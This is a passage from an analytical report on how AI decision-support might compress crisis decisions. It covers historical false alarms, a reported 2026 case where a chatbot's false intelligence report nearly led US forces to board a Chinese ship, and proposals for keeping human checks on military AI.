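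Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) goes much further, arguing that RYAN was nowhere near operational during Able Archer and that Warsaw Pact observers followed the exercise calmly. An official CIA history (1997) also judged that fears of war in that period were exaggerated, because the superpowers were not in a crisis likely to lead to nuclear war. By contrast, the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* notes that some scholars rank Able Archer with the Cuban missile crisis.

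The documents are stronger evidence of real anxiety in Moscow than of a near-launch. If Miles is right about RYAN, its computer model can't have brought the world close to war that November, and it is going too far to cite it as proof that machine advice nearly caused a nuclear war. Andropov had also feared an American attack before the programme produced anything. RYAN better illustrates how fearful leaders can design a system to look for what they already expect.

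### Thirteen days in 1962

The warning in the Cuban missile crisis was correct. On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He kept this secret for six days while his advisers argued, then announced a naval blockade. On 28 October, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. They did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba also had about a hundred smaller nuclear weapons and several times as many troops as American intelligence believed. That December, Kennedy said they would probably have chosen less wisely if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. The crisis is the best historical evidence that days of deliberation can improve a decision.

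AI might have helped by finding the missiles earlier, perhaps before they reached Cuba. But it could also have ranked the options on the first morning, when an air strike was the leading option and the estimate of Soviet forces was badly wrong.

More time also meant more chances for something to go wrong. On 27 October, a Soviet air-defence unit shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The next morning, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Operators had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, but they worked this out only after the predicted time of impact. Kennedy's deliberations were useful because both governments held back most of their forces while they talked.

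### The timetables of 1914

The start of the First World War is the usual example of military plans leaving too little time for diplomacy. If it went to war with Russia, Germany planned to defeat France first, attacking through Belgium and Luxembourg, before Russia could finish calling up its army. The plan depended on thousands of trains running on schedule, so each day of Russian mobilisation seemed to take away a day that Germany needed. On 31 July 1914, Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising.

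The next day, a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain would keep France out of the war. The Kaiser told his top general, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. The army had no plan for this smaller war, and Moltke replied that he could not improvise the movement of a million men. The ambassador had misunderstood the British offer, and by late evening the Kaiser had told Moltke to go ahead in the west.

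Many historians object that leaders in 1914 knew what they were choosing. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany had deliberately risked a European war to expand its power. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, argued that statesmen understood that mobilisation meant war and did not lose control to their generals. The dates support part of this objection. Five weeks passed between the murder of the Austrian archduke on 28 June and the German invasion of Belgium, and in the first week Germany promised to back Austria.

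The July crisis is therefore a better example of a prepared plan limiting leaders' choices once they have used up their time than of leaders having no time to think. Software can produce many more plans than Moltke's staff could and revise them in minutes, which might have given the Kaiser his eastern option. But a set of military plans will not include a diplomatic way out unless somebody asks for one.

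### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had three serious crises since the Cold War that began with an accident or a disputed incident.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. Its analysts used an unreliable method to locate the agency from street addresses, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer questioned before the strike whether the building was the arms agency, but nobody stopped the attack. The case closely resembles the Minab strike, and it happened long before Project Maven. AI could have helped by checking the target against newer maps and diplomatic address lists, since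 the embassy's new address was not secret.

Chinese officials rejected the American explanation, partly because they found it hard to believe that such an advanced military could make such a basic mistake. A government that blames a future strike on its AI could face the same disbelief.

On 1 April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its crew of 24. Each government blamed the other's pilot. Beijing depended largely on reports from its own forces on Hainan, which had a strong incentive to blame the Americans. AI could have reconstructed the flight paths within minutes, but neither government would have had much reason to accept the other's reconstruction.

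In late January 2023, a Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course, while the United States said it was for spying and shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. NORAD then adjusted its radars to pick up smaller and slower objects. Predictably, the radars detected more objects and produced more false alarms. American fighters shot down three more objects in three days, and President Biden later said that these had most likely belonged to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

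| | Embassy, 1999 | Collision, 2001 | Balloon, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crisis calls | China's president did not take Bill Clinton's call for a week | US officials spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials | China's defence minister refused a call on the day of the shootdown |
| Time to settle the main dispute | 7 months, for compensation | 11 days, for the crew | about 4½ months, for the US secretary of state's postponed visit |
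| Longer effects | China suspended military talks | China returned the plane in pieces after 3 months | The defence ministers held no talks for 14 months |

All three cases lasted days or months, and neither government came close to attacking the other. No missile was in flight, and neither side expected to lose its forces by waiting. The cases are therefore evidence against the idea that every frightening incident between the two countries will escalate within minutes.

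Nobody in the PRISM story contacts the other side, and earlier US-China crises suggest that Beijing might not have answered a call. The two presidents have had a hotline since 1998 and the defence ministries since 2008, but Chinese officials may avoid speaking before the leadership has agreed on a position. They may also refuse a call to show anger. Both explanations imply that Beijing is least likely to answer in the first hours of a crisis.

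Some calls have gone through. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart to assure him that no American attack was coming, because intelligence suggested that China feared one. No new incident had angered Beijing before those calls. New hotline proposals will have to deal with the more difficult case, when an incident has angered Beijing and Washington wants an explanation.

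### The cases nobody can study

No false warning of nuclear attack recorded in the archives led to war. If one had led to nuclear war, the archives and most historians might not have survived. So the record cannot show how often people mistake a false warning for a real one.

Even without this problem, there would be too few cases to judge the risk. As an illustration, if each of the four American threat assessments in 1979 and 1980 had had a one in ten chance of ending in war, there would still have been about a 66 percent chance that all four ended peacefully.

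Low tension between the superpowers may also have helped officers doubt the 1979 warning, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues, although the National Security Archive describes relations as already strained. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the archive summarises, thinks officials might have been jumpier during a serious dispute, or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. The Petrov and New Jersey alarms did come at tense moments, but two cases can't settle the question.

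False warnings of smaller attacks did sometimes lead to deaths. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that commanders had taken for an American spy plane, killing 269 people. The commanders were rushing because the plane was about to leave Soviet airspace.

The Gulf of Tonkin incident is even more relevant to the argument about AI advice. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported a torpedo attack that almost certainly never happened. Within hours, their commander warned that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and advised a full evaluation before any further action. He later said he believed the initial attack was real. Intercepted messages seemed to confirm the attack, but American intelligence had misread them. President Johnson ordered air strikes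 the same day, and three days later Congress gave him the authority he used to expand the war in Vietnam.

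## The false AI report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, according to CNN, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had prepared with a chatbot. Officials checked the report first and called off the operation. After the Gulf of Tonkin incident, by contrast, the United States bombed North Vietnam before anyone had finished checking whether the reported attack had happened.

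Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Cohen had also reported on the database alerts that commanders bypassed before the Minab strike. Almost everything the public knows about the ship comes from the CNN article. Many outlets summarised it, but none seems to have found its own source who knew about the operation, so their versions do not independently confirm it.

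### From a cargo list to a boarding party

While the United States was at war with Iran, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, had produced the intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

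The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. According to Ynetnews, military decision-makers are used to treating this format as reliable. The report's subject probably made it more persuasive too. The United States had gone to war vowing to prevent Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so a shipment of nuclear components to the region was just what commanders would have feared.

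The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They then stopped the operation.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others:

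| Claim | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two unnamed sources |
| The report was "entirely false" | One unnamed source |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in US intelligence | One unnamed source |
| No single standard exists for checking AI output | Several unnamed officials |

Four sources is a fairly large number for a secret operation, and their agreement makes it likely that something of this kind happened. It does not confirm each detail, because the sources may all have learned of it from the same internal account, and people who talk to journalists about an AI mistake may be unusually worried about AI.

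Some details changed as other outlets retold the story. Ynetnews attributes the detail about the boarding party to all four sources, while Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* attribute it to two. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says the United States nearly attacked the ship, although CNN described a plan to intercept and board it. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* turns the supposed nuclear components into "nuclear arms". Each change makes the episode sound more alarming or better supported than it was, and people made at least some mistakes of this kind long before chatbots.

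### What is still unknown

CNN could not determine whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A public chatbot can't search the government's classified databases, so the analyst either used a tool that could or pasted the secret signals intelligence into the chatbot. Most summaries suggest that the chatbot combined the information itself, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it information that was already combined. A government tool seems more likely, since putting secrets into a public chatbot would have been a serious security breach, and no account mentions one.

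Knowing whether the analyst used an internal or a commercial tool may not help much in judging how accurate it was. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Knowing which model the analyst used would be more useful. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that older, cheaper chatbots are more likely to make things up than the most advanced ones, though these still make mistakes.

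CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented an item that was not on the manifest, or misread a real one, because many industrial goods also have nuclear uses. Frequency converters, for example, can control factory motors or the centrifuges that enrich uranium. If the manifest listed equipment like this, the chatbot could have correctly named a possible use and the analyst could have reported it as the actual one. An investigator could catch an invented item by comparing the report with the manifest, but might need a nuclear engineer to assess a real one.

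The public accounts also omit when the analyst sent the report, when preparations began and how long the check took, so outsiders can't tell whether officials were short of time. It is unclear who ordered the preparations and whether anyone had given final approval to board. Forces often get ready before their commanders have decided, like the warship in the freighter example that sails early to keep a boarding possible. The aircraft are weak evidence of a decision too, because many American aircraft were flying over the Middle East during the war and no account describes what these were doing.

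The biggest unknown is why officials took a second look. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake but doesn't explain what prompted them to look. If a rule required officials to review the intelligence before any boarding, the safeguard worked, although late, but if someone just happened to ask where the claim came from, the United States was lucky. As with the Cold War false alarms, a mistake caught in time is little evidence of how often such checks fail.

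### The response in Washington and Beijing

The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. An unnamed defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", and that it was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The statement neither confirms nor denies the story, and the commitment to verification is hard to reconcile with officials' comments to CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no common rules for checking the results.

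Within days, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons demanded an investigation. They are their party's senior members on the committees or subcommittees that oversee intelligence, the armed forces and defence spending. They wrote to Pete Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they asked for the inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, to have unrestricted access to records of the ship episode and the Minab strike, and asked whether there had been other serious failures that the public had not heard about.

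The letter criticises the Pentagon's AI strategy for treating oversight as an obstacle to speed. It does not independently confirm the ship story, since it cites a "public report" and refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination". The senators may have known more from classified briefings, but nothing in the quoted parts of the letter shows that they did. They also name Special Operations Command Pacific as the distributor of the false report, while CNN traced only the underlying intelligence to that command.

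As members of the minority party, the senators could ask for an investigation but not order one. No inspector general appears to have announced an inquiry into the episode or published a finding by early December 2026. Coons and Reed had already introduced a bill on 8 June to require human safeguards for military AI, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026). That was more than three months before the public learned of the episode.

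The Chinese reaction seems to have been mild. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported comments from Chinese analysts, including Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. The article relied on CNN for the facts and gave no sign that Beijing had noticed the operation at the time. China's foreign ministry does not seem to have made a public statement in English. This could mean that Beijing learned of the episode from the news, or that it knew in the spring and preferred not to discuss it.

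### How well the episode fits the argument

The episode best fits the premise that people defer to machine output they have not checked. The analyst believed the chatbot, or at least passed on its claim without finding the mistake, which on the facts reported is automation bias. The commanders made a different mistake, because they apparently didn't know AI was involved. They trusted a standard report from an analyst, as they had presumably trusted many others. Even so, the organisation as a whole gave a chatbot's answer far more weight than its accuracy warranted, so the episode counts as over-reliance.

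The report's format made the claim look authoritative. Something similar happens in the invented case of the officer who pastes a model's sentence about missile parts into a standard report, but here AI also produced the formal document. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer as it first appeared on the screen, an officer might have asked what it was based on.

The episode is weaker evidence that checking is slow. Officials seem to have found the mistake in the short time between starting to look and the planned boarding. They only had to see that the intelligence did not support the claim, which did not require knowing what was in every container, and much of that intelligence was already in government files. As with the database records before the Minab strike, the delay in starting the check was a bigger problem than the time it took.

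No public evidence shows that AI shortened the time leaders felt they had to decide. A ship takes hours or days to cross the region, and no account mentions a deadline. However, several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts pressure on analysts to produce and share reports quickly. That pressure could lead to mistakes even when commanders have plenty of time.

The other two premises played no visible part. One side's response could have become the other side's warning only if China had noticed the preparations and reacted, and there is no evidence that it did. No account mentions a Chinese AI system. The chatbot also gave no military advice, as far as anyone has reported. It made a false statement about cargo, and people decided to send armed personnel in response. So the episode cannot show whether AI advice leans towards escalation, although such a false statement can plainly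 lead people to escalate. There is also no evidence that President Trump saw the report or relied on it.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, points out that the mistake happened under direct human supervision, in a month when politicians were debating AI that escapes human control. Some members of Congress had proposed an emergency "kill switch" for such systems. A kill switch would not have helped here, because the chatbot's role ended when it answered the analyst, and people spread the mistake from there.

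### An ordinary intelligence failure?

Intelligence agencies have often misidentified cargo without AI. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it, and it waited in international waters for about three weeks. China then agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which Saudi officials carried out with American advisers. They found none of the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologise.

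Nine years later, the CIA concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely to be parts for ordinary rockets, and investigators came to the same view after the invasion of 2003. The mistaken claim had been a prominent part of the case for war.

On this reading, the 2026 report was another bad assessment, and the fault lies with the people who wrote it and failed to check it. The Maritime Executive notes that companies using AI hold the human who delivers the work responsible for it. American intelligence agencies have had written standards since 2007 that require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from judgment. An analyst who followed them would have had to explain the basis for the claim about nuclear components, and the officers who prepared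 the operation could have asked for that explanation on the first day. These failures can be explained without AI, and the 1999 embassy bombing shows that human checks can fail too.

One of CNN's sources answered this view by saying, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The remark is plausible, but the episode is poor evidence for it because, without any times, nobody can tell whether the chatbot reached its conclusion faster than a careless analyst would have.

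AI may have contributed in a different way, by letting one person do work that used to involve several. Before chatbots, an analyst who saw an unfamiliar item on a manifest would have had to look it up, ignore it or ask a specialist. There was a dispute over the Iraqi tubes because the question reached engineers who knew about centrifuges, and their objection was on file even though the White House did not heed it. A chatbot can give the analyst a confident answer without anyone at the Department of Energy hearing of the question. The analyst in 2026 may have consulted specialists too, but no account mentions any.

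Writing a formal report by hand also gives an analyst a reason to go back to the evidence, since each sentence needs a source. If AI writes the report, the analyst can lose that chance to catch a mistake. An analyst with a chatbot can also send out more reports, while the number of experienced people who can question them stays about the same. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more inclined to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. This is only an impression, but it fits the survey in which trainee officers trusted military AI more than senior officers did.

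The episode was a familiar type of intelligence failure, and AI probably made it easier to commit. It would be stronger evidence against AI if an investigation showed that human analysts would have identified the cargo correctly from the same manifest, and weaker if the underlying intelligence was misleading, because a human might then have reached the same conclusion.

### How close it came to war

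One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. The Maritime Executive, by contrast, calls the cancelled operation "merely a misuse of resources", though it accepts that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

Both alarming claims leave out several steps. The Americans would have had to board the ship, and they may not have made a final decision to do so. The boarding would have had to go badly, or China would have had to respond with force. Both governments would then have had to keep escalating after learning that the cargo was harmless, which they would probably have learned soon because the boarding party would have looked in the containers. Boarding a ship is an aggressive way to verify a report, but unlike a missile strike, it does verify it.

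Past crises between the two countries also suggest that a single mistake need not lead to war. China did not retaliate militarily for the 1999 embassy bombing. But the war with Iran made the situation in 2026 more dangerous, because American forces in the region were already fighting. China has also kept warships off the Horn of Africa since 2008 to protect merchant vessels from pirates. If the ship's crew had resisted or called for help, officers on both sides might have had to make decisions before their governments could talk.

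"Almost caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers" is therefore a fairer description than "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's phrase understates the danger because it is based on the operation's outcome. The United States was preparing to use armed force against a Chinese ship because of a false report that no one had yet checked. In 1993, it had followed the Yinhe and waited for China to agree to an inspection. It has not been reported whether anyone suggested doing the same in 2026.

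## Proposals to keep time for human judgment

In spring 2026, officials found the mistake about the Chinese ship only when armed personnel were already preparing to board it. Most proposals for preventing a flash war would have people check for such mistakes earlier or keep one side's mistake from alarming the other. The table matches each proposal to the premise it would weaken.

| Proposal | Premise it would weaken | Cost | Main objection |
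|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-assisted intelligence | Leaders defer to the AI | Analysts' time | Readers may stop noticing the labels |
| Train and test users | Leaders defer to the AI | Staff time | Heads of government are unlikely to take the course |
| Require a second source before using force | Leaders defer to the AI | Hours of delay | A real threat may arrive first |
| Extend weapons rules to software that advises | Leaders defer to the AI | Slower targeting | The rival may keep its speed |
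| Let only people start cyberattacks on nuclear command systems | Responses become warnings | Slower cyber operations | Neither side can verify it |
| Set up a hotline for AI incidents | Checking stays slow, and responses become warnings | Officers on call | Nobody may answer, or the caller may lie |
| Build delays into the software | Leaders feel short of time | Lower readiness if an attack is real | The rival may not wait |
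| Prompt leaders to contact the other side | Checking stays slow | A few minutes | Leaders can ignore a prompt |
| Ban machine recommendations for strategic attack | Advice leans towards escalation | Options that only software would find | Designers can evade it |

### Labels that stay with the claim

Labels are probably the easiest safeguard to add. For each important claim in a report, the analyst or the software would record the original source, any AI model that interpreted it, and whether a person had checked the claim against the source. An officer reading about the Chinese ship would then have seen that the claim about nuclear components came from a chatbot's interpretation of a cargo list.

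A general notice that AI helped to write a report would be much less useful than labels on individual claims. Half a million Pentagon staff use chatbots nearly every day, so the notice could soon appear on most documents. Labelling claims takes more work, and at two minutes each, twenty claims would add 40 minutes to a report unless the software recorded the sources itself. The source record also has to stay with a claim when someone copies that claim into a slide.

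Labels could also lead people to reject correct warnings. Israeli personnel in the targeting experiments trusted information less when it came from software, although more detail removed the difference. A label that names the underlying evidence would let readers judge a warning by that evidence as well as by the machine's involvement.

### Training and limits on use

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that people pass an examination before they use decision-support systems in lethal operations, and that their units regularly renew a certificate. Each unit would also have an officer who records AI mistakes, much as the armed services already record accidents.

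The experiments on over-reliance suggest that a short introductory course could make the problem worse, since people with a little knowledge of AI followed its advice more often than people with almost none. Feedback worked better, so instructors could plant false reports in exercises and tell participants afterwards which ones they had missed. The people who write the president's briefings could be tested this way, even though the president won't be.

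CSET also wants commanders to set the time, place and circumstances in which their forces may use a system. CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a missile will land, but nobody has comparable laws, or enough data, to predict what an enemy will do. A commander could therefore accept a system's missile tracks but keep its estimates of enemy intentions out of urgent briefings. In the PRISM story, this limit would have kept the estimate of a coming Chinese strike from reaching the White House.

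### Why Directive 3000.09 does not cover advice

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, applies to weapons that choose their own targets and to partly automated weapons that attack targets a person has chosen. Software that analyzes intelligence, proposes targets or ranks a commander's options does not release a weapon, so it falls outside the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways trace this gap to an assumption that people keep their judgment as long as software only advises them. They think this is wrong because the software narrows the options before anyone sees them.

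Under one proposal, the Pentagon would extend the directive. One named person would answer for each attack in which AI proposed the target or recommended lethal force, and operators would review every AI-generated target at each stage. Lawyers would examine the software as a "means or method of warfare". The system would also keep a readable log of its reasoning, which could help investigators, although a language model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

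Careful review would take away much of the speed that the Pentagon is paying for. Army leaders hope to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each decision, the Army would need 167 people working without a break, compared with the cell of about 20 in its exercises. The Army could reserve the full review for attacks that might widen a war, such as any strike on Chinese forces.

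In 2018, Price and colleagues proposed widening the directive, ending its exemption for autonomous cyber systems that cause physical damage, and adding guidance on systems whose effects could multiply when they interact.

The Pentagon had an opportunity to make such changes in 2026. President Trump gave it 90 days from 5 June to update the directive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). It is unclear whether it met the 3 September deadline. The stated aim was to make AI respect the chain of command, which an update could do without covering advice from AI. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills, one on human responsibility and one on AI training for the armed forces. Congress had passed neither by late November, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

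### What a person needs in order to refuse

Many rules for military AI rely on a person approving the machine's proposal at the end. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that this is far too late. An officer who has 45 seconds and sees only the software's evidence can refuse a strike but has no grounds for doing so.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Stanislav Petrov had time to doubt the alarm he received in 1983, and asks what he would have done with dozens of confident alerts that each required a reply. Petrov could also check the satellite warning against ground radar, and his job was to judge it. An officer who has to justify refusals but not approvals will probably approve.

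Kahn (2025), who also worked on the aircraft experiments, is more sceptical of human control. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn argues that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security and can cause accidents. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, for example, the Navy tells the pilot to keep both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably. Kahn would put more effort into testing, training and clear responsibility.

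Users have good reason to trust the fighter because the Navy has watched it do the same physical task thousands of times, but nobody can test an AI adviser on thousands of US-China crises. A leader's doubts about the adviser are therefore more valuable than a pilot's manual control, provided that the leader has time to act on them.

### A second source for a ship six hours from port

Suppose a report written with AI claims that a freighter due to dock in six hours is carrying banned weapons. A rule forbids boarding until a second, independent source confirms the cargo. The nearest warship needs an hour to reach the freighter and another to board it, so the commander has four hours to decide. If the warship leaves at once, the commander has five hours. These figures and the times in the table are invented.

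| Possible check | Time needed | Does it satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A second chatbot reads the same report | 5 minutes | No, it adds no evidence |
| An analyst reads the original cargo list | 1 hour | No, but it may expose a mistake |
| Officials question the workers who loaded the freighter | 3 hours | Yes |
| A satellite photographs the deck | 9 hours | Yes, but too late |

The commander should start the second and third checks immediately. The cargo list alone cannot confirm the weapons, because smugglers falsify such lists. But comparing the report with the intelligence behind it seems to have been enough to stop the operation in spring 2026.

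The rule will sometimes let weapons through. Suppose 100 reports like this one arrive over several years and 30 are true. The dock workers confirm 24 of the true reports and wrongly confirm 7 of the false ones.

| | Board on the first report | Wait for a second source |
|---|---|---|
| Ships with weapons boarded | 30 | 24 |
| Ships with weapons missed | 0 | 6 |
| Harmless ships boarded | 70 | 7 |

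Waiting prevents 63 needless boardings but misses six real cargoes. It is the better policy unless missing a cargo is more than about ten times as bad as boarding a harmless Chinese ship. Waiting is therefore better if the suspected cargo is a few crates of rifles, but not if it is a nuclear warhead.

The commander also needs to know what to do if nobody at the loading port answers. The commander could follow the freighter and ask for an inspection where it docks, which is roughly how the Yinhe dispute ended in 1993. That won't work if the destination port belongs to the government that ordered the weapons. In that case, a senior official could waive the rule and record the reason in writing. Waivers should be inconvenient to obtain, because commanders reportedly bypassed database alerts for convenience before the Minab strike.

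### When waiting is the greater danger

A three-hour check is too slow for an incoming missile. A requirement for two sources could still work in the earlier example of a 30-minute flight, because radar confirms the launch with 12 minutes left. A ship's crew under attack may have only seconds, so any workable rule has to exempt immediate self-defence. Officials could stretch that exemption well beyond such cases. The Chinese leaders in the PRISM story, for example, also believed they were about to be attacked.

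An enemy can exploit a delay it knows about. If American forces may not respond until radar confirms a satellite warning, the enemy has a reason to blind the radar first. Well-hidden submarines and sturdy communications make waiting safer, but they cost far more than labeling reports.

Requiring more evidence for steps that nobody can undo would limit both dangers. A commander could send a warship toward a freighter on a single doubtful report, but would need a second source to board the freighter and even stronger evidence to sink it.

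### What Biden and Xi agreed in 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024. Both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement but that it showed a shared intention. The statement didn't define control or provide a way to check compliance.

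Shanahan reads the principle as covering authorising and carrying out a nuclear launch, but not conventional strikes, cyberattacks, early warning or advice to leaders. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that people sometimes misstate the principle as a ban on all AI in nuclear command systems, which he considers a serious mistake.

The Biden administration went further in its own 2022 nuclear policy, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover a machine-written warning. But an analyst who pastes a chatbot's claim into a report is also a human in the loop, so even this wording would not guarantee that anyone had checked the claim.

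The 2024 statement does not weaken any of the five premises, because the argument already assumes that a person approves every step. Scharre and Depp (2026) call the statement a valuable first step but say much work remains. China probably gave up little by agreeing to it. Singer argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else.

### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

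In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed broader limits in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Participants cannot commit their governments, but their work helps inform official talks.

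Sisson proposes that only people be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Without this rule, a program could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim would have minutes to work out whether anyone had ordered the attack. The rule would slow cyber defence, because a program that could strike back in seconds would have to wait for a person's approval. It could also fail if a person approved a limited operation and the program then spread. Jiang's proposed ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems comes closer to covering that case. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

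Jiang wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Without a shared definition, American officers might take it to mean that a person approves each target, while Chinese officers take it to mean only that a person switched the system on, and both could honestly claim to comply. To protect against bad advice from a machine, the definition would also have to state how much time the person needs and what other evidence they must see. A more precise definition would require each side to reveal more about how its forces work.

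Jiang's proposed military hotline for AI incidents would let one government tell the other that a strange cyber operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Satellites cannot provide this kind of evidence about intentions. But an attacker could make the same claim to gain time, and China has often left American crisis calls unanswered. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing first need a habit of talking. Regular test calls between named officers would be an easy way to start one.

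The hotline would also depend on labels. Until shortly before the planned boarding in spring 2026, American officials could not have told Beijing that AI had misled them.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held AI talks alongside trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Several meetings followed.

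| Date in 2026 | Place | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Washington | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 2–3 November | Washington | Defence officials discuss crisis communications |
| 18–20 November | Shanghai | Military officials discuss unsafe encounters |
| 19 November | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agree to keep people involved in military AI decisions, according to a US official |

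The September commitments are the firmest, because both governments published them in nearly identical words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Neither text defines an incident or names the officials who would take a call. No public evidence shows that the channel was working by early December.

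US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models and to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better testing could improve the advice leaders receive, but he did not mention military decision-support systems in the reported remarks.

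After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he considered this one of the trip's main achievements. If both governments put the agreement into practice, it would extend the principle of human control well beyond nuclear weapons.

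The evidence for the understanding is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi said that AI should always remain under human control but did not mention a military rule. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance.

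Even if put in writing, Bessent's wording would have allowed both the fictional war of 2024 and the real preparations to board the Chinese ship, because people made the decisions in both cases. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the two countries need to define which decisions must be left to people. Otherwise, he warned, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

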